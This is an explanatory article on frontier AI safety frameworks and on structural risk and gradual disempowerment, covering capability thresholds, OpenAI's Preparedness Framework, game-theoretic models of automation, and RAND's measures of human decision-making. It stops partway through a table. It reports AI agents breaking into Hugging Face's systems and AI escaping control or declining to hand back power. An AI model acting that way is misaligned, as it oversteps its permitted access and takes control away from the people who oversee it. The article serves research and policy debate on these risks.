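# Structural Risk, Gradual Disempowerment and the Limits of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

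## How safety frameworks work and what structural risk means

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's policy on which severe harms it tests its highly capable AI models for, and what it will do if a model could cause one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, had followed by the end of 2025. Most of the harms these frameworks cover are attacks or failures that one model could bring about, such as someone building a biological weapon with its help. Structural risk is the risk of harm from the way AI changes incentives and institutions, rather than from a single misuse or malfunction. One proposed outcome of this kind is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace them step by step. Researchers and developers disagree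 about whether safety frameworks can or should address such risks.

### From threat model to release

Frameworks differ in wording, but most follow the same steps in roughly the same order. For example, a developer working under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) might have a new model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

The work starts with a threat model, which describes how something the model can do could lead to a specific harm. In this case, a person with basic technical training wants to cause mass casualties but lacks the skill. OpenAI's tests divide making a biological weapon into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), and a capable model could supply missing know-how at each one. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic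 damage. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reviews and approves the threat model. OpenAI tracks a danger this closely only if it meets five selection criteria.

The company uses the threat model to set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. Biology has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a threat without human involvement. If the baseline moved forward each year instead of staying at 2021, each new model might seem to add very little.

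Other developers draw the line in nearby places. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree in making and deploying chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Microsoft's High level also covers meaningful help to a doctoral-level expert who is working on a new threat, according to the side-by-side comparison in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

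OpenAI then tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, using its strongest settings and the best available scaffolding (software that lets the model use tools and work in steps), to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Every covered model goes through automated tests, and OpenAI decides beforehand what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. In biology, these tests cover sensitive information at all five stages, including troubleshooting laboratory processes, and check whether the model can act directly, for instance by ordering precursor materials online. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results in a Capabilities Report. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a deep dive, which may involve laboratory studies, tests by outside organisations, or experts who try to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI treats even a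 thorough test as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to elicit them.

If the group concludes that the model has reached High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release, along with security controls that include protection of the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Staff list the plausible ways the release could lead to the harm, match safeguards to each, and decide how to measure the safeguards' effectiveness and how effective they must be. To stop a would-be bioterrorist, the company can train the model to keep refusing despite jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a refusal). It can also monitor use and stop people who get through, or give access only to trusted users. Anthropic uses a similar mix and also pays bounties to outsiders who find a working jailbreak. A model that might cause harm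 on its own initiative calls for other measures, such as human and AI oversight of its actions and tight limits on its permissions. OpenAI gathers all this into a Safeguards Report, which must include an estimate of the remaining risk.

The last step is the decision to release. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose alternatives. OpenAI's leadership then decides, with oversight from a committee of the board. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it remains more protective than the other developer. This exception is based on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk already posed by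 others' models.

OpenAI has a stricter rule for Critical models, requiring safeguards during development as well as before release. The 2025 text commits the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated its model Astra as the first to reach Critical, in cybersecurity rather than biology, and announced stronger safeguards for its release.

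### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In the biological example, the capability threshold is meaningful help to a novice. A risk threshold might be that releasing the model must not raise the chance of a malicious actor acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01%.

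Older industries routinely use such numbers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

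Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but risk from AI is hard to estimate. Aviation engineers have long records of component failures, while nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies start with the risk they are willing to accept, model how a capability could lead to harm, and find the point at which the risk would exceed that limit. That point becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on to make decisions.

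Companies have mostly skipped the beginning of that procedure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve frameworks with risk management practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Many thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without stating a measurable condition. An outsider can often learn from a framework which abilities will prompt a response, but rarely what level of danger the company considers tolerable.

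### Who publishes frameworks, and how firm they are

The twelve developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and it spread quickly after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish a framework. Four more joined later. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the twenty signatories had published nothing by the end of 2025, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

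Developers adopted the first frameworks voluntarily, and Anthropic still calls its policy voluntary. But California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and developers can show compliance with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires one. Stelling and colleagues note that under SB 53 a company can face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. In May, OpenAI (2026) responded to both sets of rules with a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

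The frameworks also change often. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026, and describes it as a living document. The third generation, which began in February 2026, separated what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but cannot commit to alone. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too, after Astra neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Revision is reasonable for a young practice, but frequent changes make it hard to hold companies to their promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.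 Their overall scores for the frameworks range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are based on written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

Each step of a framework starts from a model and a path from that model to a harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that much of the danger from AI does not arise this way. Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone uses AI unethically, for example by making deepfakes (realistic synthetic video, images or audio) to disrupt politics. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

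Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk to the categories of accident and misuse, and their leading example is nuclear deterrence. A state holds back from attacking a nuclear rival because enough of the rival's weapons would survive to strike back. AI could improve the collection and analysis of data so much that one side could track the other's missiles and submarines and destroy them first. A side that feared this would be under pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if its motives were purely defensive. War could break out even though no AI system had malfunctioned, been misused or taken part in the fighting. They identify similar mechanisms in the economy, where AI may favour very large firms or make it steadily more attractive to replace workers with machines.

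Their test is whether a change in one agent's behaviour would have greatly reduced the chance of harm. In a case of misuse or accident it would have, for example if a user had been less malicious or an engineer more careful. In a structural case, the level of risk would have stayed much the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. The European railway system of 1914 is an older example. On one prominent but still contested reading, its interlocking timetables forced states into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped cause the First World War, although the trains ran as their designers intended.

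Real cases rarely fit neatly into one category, and the article itself describes an accident with structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that braking off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post that builds on the article, treats structural risk as overlapping with misuse and accident, and warns that a category of risks where structure matters especially would have vague boundaries. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*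 that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

Neither point defeats the idea, but they do mean that "structural" works better as a description of causes than as a category for sorting harms, and that reducing accidents may also reduce part of a structural problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded for policy that when a situation pushes everyone towards risky action, only coordinated change is likely to help, through regulation at home and shared norms or treaties abroad.

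### From structure to gradual disempowerment

A month after that article, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published *What failure looks like* (2019), which developed a similar idea into a scenario about humanity as a whole. He argued that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure than goals they cannot. For example, it is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. As such systems take over more of the work of companies and governments, society increasingly pursues the measurable proxies, and people gradually lose the ability to correct its course. He called this "going out with a whimper". He also described a more sudden failure, in which AI systems that seek influence for themselves escape control.

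Christiano's scenario still depends on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) focuses instead on how systems interact. In its central story, companies automate their management to keep up with one another and trade increasingly among themselves, until this automated economy uses up resources that humans need to survive. No single company could prevent this by stopping, since others would take its place. Critch calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to produce the same result whoever fills the roles in it. The idea is very close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche.

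In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt catastrophe, typically caused by a superintelligent system that escapes control. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption, which weaken society's resilience until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

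In 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues gave the slow version its current name in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that even without a sudden takeover, AI could incrementally replace people and erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state until the loss became irreversible. All four works use reasoning about incentives and imagined scenarios to describe how such an erosion might happen, but judging whether it will happen requires other evidence.

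Critics of safety frameworks argue that rules tied to one model's capabilities cannot detect harm that builds up across many models, firms and years. Defenders reply that frameworks already address part of the problem and could address more. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes capability thresholds common to all developers, so that caution does not put the more careful ones at a disadvantage. Others reply that incentives and institutions are the responsibility of governments, which can bind every firm at once. Sceptics doubt that gradual disempowerment will happen, or think that nobody has defined it well enough to tell.

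## How human influence could erode without a single dangerous model

Safety frameworks start with a model, but Kulveit and his co-authors start with institutions. They argue that firms, governments and cultures have served people as well as they have because these institutions could not run without people. If AI systems can do the work instead, institutions will have less reason to serve people, who could then lose their influence even if no model misbehaves and nobody plans to take it from them.

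Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues circulated the argument in January 2025 and published it that July as *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A position paper argues for a view and need not report an experiment.

### Explicit control and implicit alignment

People steer institutions partly through explicit control, as when voters replace a government or customers stop buying a product. Kulveit and colleagues also describe implicit alignment, in which an institution stays roughly in line with people's interests because it depends on them to function. A firm needs workers who are skilled, reasonably healthy and willing to turn up. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers, and officials to carry out its orders. A song or a religious custom lasts only as long as people pass it on.

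Implicit alignment does not require goodwill, since even a government that cares only about its army has a reason to feed and educate its recruits. It also reinforces explicit control, because a ruler who ignores an election needs police, clerks and soldiers to cooperate, and workers can strike in response.

David Duvenaud, a co-author, teaches computer science at the University of Toronto and used to lead a team at Anthropic. He applied this idea to democracy in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and argued that democracy owes more to competition than to moral enlightenment, because countries that educated ordinary people and let them share in government ended up with stronger armies and higher output.

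That is one reading of a long and contested history. The thesis needs only the weaker claim that institutions' need for people was one of the main things that kept them serving people's interests. The lay summary of the ICML paper makes the stronger claim that the arrangement has been stable only because institutions needed people to take part. If law, habit and conscience also matter, institutions might keep serving people for some time after they stopped needing them.

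### What changes when AI does the work

Earlier machines displaced workers too, but people moved into new tasks that the machines could not do. The thesis assumes that AI will eventually do the new tasks too, better and more cheaply than people. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, objects that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

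A job gives people influence in two ways. Their wages let them buy things, which gives firms a reason to produce what they want. They can also withhold their work by striking, resigning or refusing to do what they think is wrong. When a firm replaces workers with AI systems, both kinds of influence shrink. People can still choose between products, but as their share of total spending falls, firms have more reason to produce for other firms, governments and the automated economy itself.

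This could happen without every job disappearing. Economists often point out that people will always be relatively best at something, so employing them for it will be profitable. Duvenaud doubts that this principle, comparative advantage, offers much protection. People would be so slow and unreliable compared with machines that involving them in fast automated production might cost more than they contribute. Investors who expected this would stop funding education because automation would bring a better return, and people would fall further behind.

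Wiblin objected that if people own the AI systems, the profits go to people, who would be richer than ever. Duvenaud compared these owners to the English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new industrial wealth went to others. He also pointed to kings, who once held absolute power and became figureheads. He fears that people would become the nominal owners of a machine economy that they neither run nor understand, and that nobody would have much reason to respect their claims. But he called this one of the fuzzier parts of the story and said he had no decisive argument against people collecting a small rent forever. The aristocracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who displaced it were other people, with legal claims of their own.

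In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit argues that states need citizens to pay taxes and fight, and that states without this need are less likely to be democratic. He compares them to oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because their rulers do not depend on most citizens' taxes. Political scientists call a country that lives mainly on income from sources like oil a rentier state. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends the comparison to a government that raises most of its revenue from AI capital instead of wages, and so loses a reason to attend to its citizens. Norway, a well-known exception, was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one. Rentier income may therefore do more to prevent accountability from developing than to undo it where it already exists, which would make the comparison less alarming for established democracies.

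Duvenaud also describes how a democracy might give way. At first, politicians who take advice from AI systems would probably represent their voters better. Then people would start to fear for their jobs, and every party would promise to protect those jobs, but no party could slow automation without the country falling behind others. If 30% or 40% of people had no work and a great deal of free time, they could protest far more than people do now, and governments might restrict civil liberties in response. Governments would also have one less reason to protect those liberties, because the economy would no longer depend on citizens going to work and moving about freely.

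A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might make politics more bitter. If the total is fixed, one group can get more only if another gets less, so each has a reason to argue that the other's way of life deserves less support. Duvenaud conceded that this would not necessarily happen if people could persuade the government to increase the total. Elections might continue while the range of policies a government could carry out narrowed.

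A loss of human influence over culture would be harder to see, because no payroll or tax return would record it. Until now, every belief, story and fashion has needed human minds to spread. Ideas that badly harmed the people who held them tended to lose adherents. This filter was slow and unreliable, but it favoured cultures that people could live with. AI systems can now write, recommend, converse and learn from one another's output, so an idea could spread widely among machines, and from them to people, without passing through that filter. People also lose some explicit control over culture when they choose only from what a recommendation system offers them.

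*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of human influence begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have radicalised political debate and shifted elections. Researchers still disagree about how large those effects were, and the argument about culture remains less developed than those about the economy and the state.

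### Why firms and states may not be able to stop

People who see the problem coming may still go along with it, partly because of competitive dynamics, the pressure that makes each firm or state adopt AI faster than it would choose to if its rivals held back. Suppose two lenders use AI to approve loans, and both employ people to check the decisions. The numbers here are illustrative and show each firm's profit.

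| | Firm B keeps human review | Firm B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps human review** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **Firm A drops it** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

Review costs money and slows the business down, so a firm that drops it can undercut one that keeps it and take its customers. If firm B keeps review, firm A earns 14 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If firm B drops review, firm A earns 7 by dropping it too and 4 by keeping it. Firm A therefore earns more by dropping review whatever firm B does, and the same is true for firm B. Both firms drop it and earn 7 each instead of 10, because neither gains customers from the other and both pay for errors that nobody catches.

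A promise between the firms would not help, because each would gain by breaking it. A penalty of more than 4 for dropping review would help, because each firm would then earn more by keeping it, whatever the other did. The result also depends on how the payoffs rank. If customers punished careless lenders so heavily that a firm dropping review alone earned 9 instead of 14, two firms that kept review could continue to do so.

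Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, prove a related result for a whole industry. In their model, several identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the firm money, but the workers it lays off then spend less on what the industry sells. The firm keeps all of the saving but shares the lost sales with the other firms.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, each task a firm automates saves it *s* but loses the industry *ℓ* in spending. There are *N* firms, and *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder as a firm does more of it. A firm acting alone counts only its own part of the lost sales, *ℓ*/*N*, and automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks. Firms deciding together would count the whole loss and automate only (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The difference, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, is automation that harms the firms' owners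 as well as their workers, and it grows with the number of competitors.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with a case in which AI does a task for 30% of the wage, laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half of what they earn on the industry's products. Automating a job that pays 100 saves the firm 70 but reduces spending on the industry's products by 35. With many firms, each ignores almost all of that loss, and the industry automates twice as much as would be best for the firms as a group. With two firms, each counts half the loss, and they automate one and a half times as much as would be best. In both cases a firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, so firms automate too much even if they foresee the outcome.

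If automation doesn't get harder as firms do more of it, the model can become the same problem the lenders face. When automating a task saves a firm more than its own share of the resulting lost sales, but less than the total lost by all firms, every firm replaces its entire workforce and all of them end up with lower profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compared six policies and found that only a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss it imposes on other firms, removed the excess automation. Voluntary agreements, retraining and a universal basic income did not.

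The model supports one link in the thesis, that individually sensible choices can add up to an outcome nobody wants. But the harm in the model comes from lost customers rather than the loss of human judgement, and it depends on laid-off workers staying poorer. If they quickly found equally well-paid work, *ℓ* would be zero and the excess would disappear. The evidence on jobs, which a later section covers, is therefore directly relevant to the argument.

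States face a similar pressure in war. CBS News gives the example of armies that use AI to make battlefield decisions. A side that relied more on people would decide more slowly, so its commanders would feel pressure to delegate as much as the enemy did.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and decision-making shrinks, although they may live better than before. If an economy grew a hundredfold while people's share of its income fell from 100% to 5%, they would still have five times as much to spend. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need, such as food, housing or safety.

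The same distinction applies to government and culture. An efficient state might provide excellent services to citizens who had no real say in it, or it might stop protecting them. People might enjoy films and music that few humans helped make, or they might live in a culture that actively harmed them.

Duvenaud expects the comfortable stage to come first and perhaps last a long time. Goods and services would become very cheap, and there might be little pressure to take anything more from people. The danger would come after the machine economy had doubled many times and something basic, perhaps land or energy, had become scarce. He imagines a family living in luxury on an acre that could otherwise support computing for millions of virtual beings. Whoever was then making the decisions might come to see the family's life as a selfish waste. This is a long chain of speculation, and it assumes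 that society would grant such beings moral standing. Relative disempowerment is easier to imagine and would matter even if the rest never followed, because people's comfort would depend on decisions they could not influence.

### How the losses could reinforce one another

People who lose influence in one part of society normally try to recover it through another. Workers who cannot win better terms from their employers, for example, can elect a government that strengthens their rights. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken these remedies at the same time, because the economy, culture and the state shape one another.

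Suppose voters wanted a law to keep people in certain jobs. Companies that profited from automation would have money to lobby against it and fund campaigns that made it look backward. If they succeeded, automation would go further, and they would have more money for the next campaign. The government would receive more of its revenue from those companies and less from taxes on wages. It might also use AI to shape public opinion, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. People who worked with AI systems all day and confided in them in the evening might see little wrong with giving them a larger part in public life.

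Such loops can also run the other way, as when a strong labour movement wins laws that make it stronger. The thesis gives the direction in which AI would push each link but little indication of how strongly, so it leaves open whether the pressures would overwhelm people's attempts to resist them or only make resistance harder.

### Why the loss might be permanent

A society can delegate a great deal and still take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which classifies ways AI could ruin civilisation, therefore separates how much influence people have at a given time from the probability that they will lose it permanently. It represents the level of influence as a number between 0 and 1. It counts a loss as permanent only if no realistic means of restoring that influence remain, so even a severe interruption does not qualify if it is temporary.

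Kulveit and colleagues argue that this mutual reinforcement could make the loss of human influence effectively irreversible. People correct their institutions by voting, spending, striking and persuading one another. The process would weaken these powers, so by the time the damage was plain, people might be unable to repair it. Kulveit and colleagues add that the loss could plausibly end in human extinction, because it would be global and human life takes substantial resources. Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. That is a personal judgement, and other researchers would put the figure far lower.

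In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American public policy research organisation RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives more practical reasons why people might struggle to regain control. AI systems in control would have to decide to hand power back, and they might not. People might no longer have the skills to take over. Removing AI from every decision process that relied on it could also be very costly and complex.

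The loss of skills may have a tipping point. In a model described by MIT, people who get good advice from AI put less effort into learning for themselves, which shrinks the common stock of knowledge their learning had added to. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI does more harm than good. Once the common stock falls below a critical level, it may not recover. The result comes from a model, but it shows how a tool could undermine shared knowledge even when it gives every user good advice.

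### Counting who still decides

Because the danger lies in a long series of small, reasonable steps, people would need a way to see how far they had gone. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) built one for RAND in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. The model's main idea is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a matter if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive without any one of its members.

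In a committee of five people that decides by majority, for example, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all entirely human. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the size and membership of minimal coalitions and how decisive coalitions are distributed. They also describe three ways AI can reduce people's part in decisions.

*Human disenfranchisement* means that fewer people take part in deciding. If the organisation abolished two of the five seats because software now did the work, any two of the remaining three people could settle a matter.

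*AI enfranchisement* means that AI systems join the people who make decisions. If the organisation gave the two seats to AI systems, a majority would still take three votes and there would still be ten minimal coalitions, but only one would consist entirely of people. If a third AI system then replaced another person, the AI systems could outvote the people, who would need at least one AI system's vote to pass anything.

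*Agenda control* means that AI shapes which options reach the people who decide. People might still hold all five seats and vote freely, but only between two proposals that a system had picked from fifty. A count of votes would show no change. Boudreaux considers this the subtlest route, since people would not know about the options the system had left out.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state in which only one minimal coalition remains, and it is decisive for every choice. The committee had ten ways to assemble a majority, so a member who lost one vote could find other allies for the next. In the end state, there is only one group to win over. A small circle of human rulers would also fit this description, so it has to be used together with the measure of who belongs to the coalition. The model gives researchers a way to describe how far erosion has gone, but estimating how likely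 erosion is requires other evidence.

Few organisations publish lists of their decisive coalitions, so Boudreaux also suggests warning signs that are easier to observe: how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and whether a system's authority covers one task or many. Changes in these signs over time matter more than any single measurement.

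Overrides are the hardest of these signs to interpret. If officials who used to reject eight recommendations in a hundred now reject one, the system may have improved, or the officials may have stopped checking carefully. An auditor could find out by adding known errors to the recommendations and counting how many the officials catch. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes his own research in which people given direct answers by an AI system came to rely on it more, and later missed even obvious mistakes. Officials may therefore approve recommendations without exercising judgement, even when a rule requires human review.

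Moon and Boudreaux focus on decisions that people make together. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how far conversations with an AI model may weaken individual users' control over their own situations, so one measure could rise without the other rising.

RAND is developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new model might affect human decision-making in the settings where people use it. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They say organisations should check whether they could still restore human decision-making, which means keeping people who know how to do the work.

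### The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues want to start with measurement too, using indicators for each domain, such as the share of income that still goes to people, how much of what people read and watch comes from AI, and how far laws have become too complex to follow without it. Duvenaud told Wiblin about plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index to bring such measures together. He also described testing forecasts by training AI models only on text written before a certain date, such as 1950, and checking how well they predict what happened next. If the method worked, governments could use similar models to compare the likely effects of different policies.

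Other proposals would limit AI's influence directly. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own or control, and tax their revenue to support people and keep them involved. The political case for such a tax weakens as the problem grows, so *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to tax AI while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. In the CBS News article, Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, argues for "strategic friction", which means building in points where a person has to stop and think. All these measures make AI slower or more expensive to use, so a firm or country that adopts them alone faces the same problem as the careful lender.

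Other proposals would increase people's influence rather than restrict AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that would faithfully argue for an individual's interests. These delegates could help citizens keep up with institutions that already use AI. But Duvenaud doubts that governments would let the public have systems powerful enough to organise effective protest, and expects them to keep the strongest models for themselves. He has also suggested treating the principles that developers train into AI systems as seriously as a national constitution.

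Finally, Kulveit and colleagues call for research on how to keep a society of interacting people, institutions and AI systems working in people's interests. Most alignment research tries to make one system do what its designers intend. Kulveit and colleagues consider this necessary but not sufficient, because a perfectly obedient system can still replace a person whose influence came from their work. They write that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human influence.

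## Why thresholds for single models miss structural risks

Kulveit and colleagues object that most alignment research deals with one AI system at a time, and safety frameworks work the same way. Critics argue that every developer could follow its own framework while people in general kept losing influence.

### The argument

The criticism has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A safety framework requires a developer to act when tests show that one of its models has reached a capability threshold.
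2. The amount of structural harm depends mainly on how widely institutions use AI, for which decisions, and in place of whom.
3. No single release makes a decisive difference to that harm, because many releases by many developers each contribute a little.
4. Structural harm can therefore keep growing without any framework requiring any developer to act.

The argument depends on the claim that no single release tips the balance, as well as the claim about use. If one release did tip it, the developer might still catch the problem by testing that model carefully. Exhaust tests for cars have a similar limitation. Every car on the road can pass, and a city's air can still get worse because there are more cars. The tests are still worth keeping, but they are not enough as a city's only policy on air pollution.

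This conclusion leaves open whether structural harm will grow, and it does not imply that frameworks fail against the dangers developers wrote them for. OpenAI's handling of its model Astra is an example of a threshold working as intended. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a few days of internal tests in early August 2026 showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity, and the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent, and planned further tests with government agencies. The threshold could be applied because OpenAI had a particular model to test, a dated result, and work that it could stop.

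### An illustration with forty releases

Structural change may offer none of these. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes 10% of a country's loan decisions without a person reviewing them. Over two years, five developers release eight models each, forty in all. Some are cheaper than earlier models, and others read longer documents or work better with the banks' software. After each release, the banks delegate one more percentage point of their decisions. By the end, AI makes 50% of the decisions without review.

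Suppose also that no results change on the tests that the five frameworks require. Those tests mostly concern weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research, and a model can get better at reading payslips without getting better at any of them. Each developer finds no new danger and goes ahead, complying fully with its own rules.

Some of the forty releases might not need a fresh assessment. OpenAI applies its framework to every frontier model it plans to release, and to significant changes in how it offers an existing one, such as letting customers fine-tune it (adjust it with further training). It covers smaller updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large jump in capability. A bank's decision to use the same model for more of its loans would not require a new assessment.

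In reality, test results would rise over two years, and one of the models might well reach a High threshold in cybersecurity. Its developer would then add protections against hackers, and the banks would keep using it for loans.

It is also hard to say which release was responsible. If one developer had withheld all eight of its models, the share would have stopped at 42%, assuming its customers found no substitute. If they had bought from a rival instead, the share would still have reached 50%. Each developer could truthfully report that its latest model had added only one percentage point.

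None of this shows that the result is harmful. Applicants might get quicker and fairer decisions, and banks that regretted the change could hire loan officers again. The harm Kulveit and colleagues describe would require the same drift in hiring, welfare, policing and many other areas, to the point where people could no longer reverse it. But the five frameworks would give no signal, whether the change was benign or dangerous.

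An industry-wide threshold for the total would have to bind all five developers at once. Suppose they agree to act when the automated share reaches 25%, and they release models in a fixed rotation. The fifteenth release reaches the limit, and it belongs to whichever developer goes last in the rotation. That developer has contributed three points, the same as each of the others. If it holds its model back, the next release by another developer reaches the limit instead. Somebody would also have to collect figures from the banks, because each developer knows only its own customers.

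### Gradual disempowerment and OpenAI's five criteria

A company could still decide to track structural risks. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, is a good test of how easily they would fit, because it has explicit rules for what to track. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, which OpenAI measures at every covered release, only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". A footnote in the framework credits Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* with partly informing the criteria.

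| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does gradual disempowerment meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm | Probably |
| Measurable | Capability tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Not on a strict reading |
| Severe | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Only in its absolute form, or on a broad reading of "damage" |
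| Net new | An outcome that nobody could bring about with the tools of, for example, 2021 | Yes, at the scale of a whole society |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that they have no feasible way to repair | Only if the loss really is permanent |

The plausibility criterion is easy to meet, since someone only has to identify a path. Kulveit and colleagues have traced one from the replacement of workers to the weakening of the institutions that depended on them. The criterion sets no minimum probability, so this path can qualify even if it is unlikely. However, the path has to start from a capability, and OpenAI's three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Gradual disempowerment would need a much broader capability, such as the ability to do most of the work that people now do.

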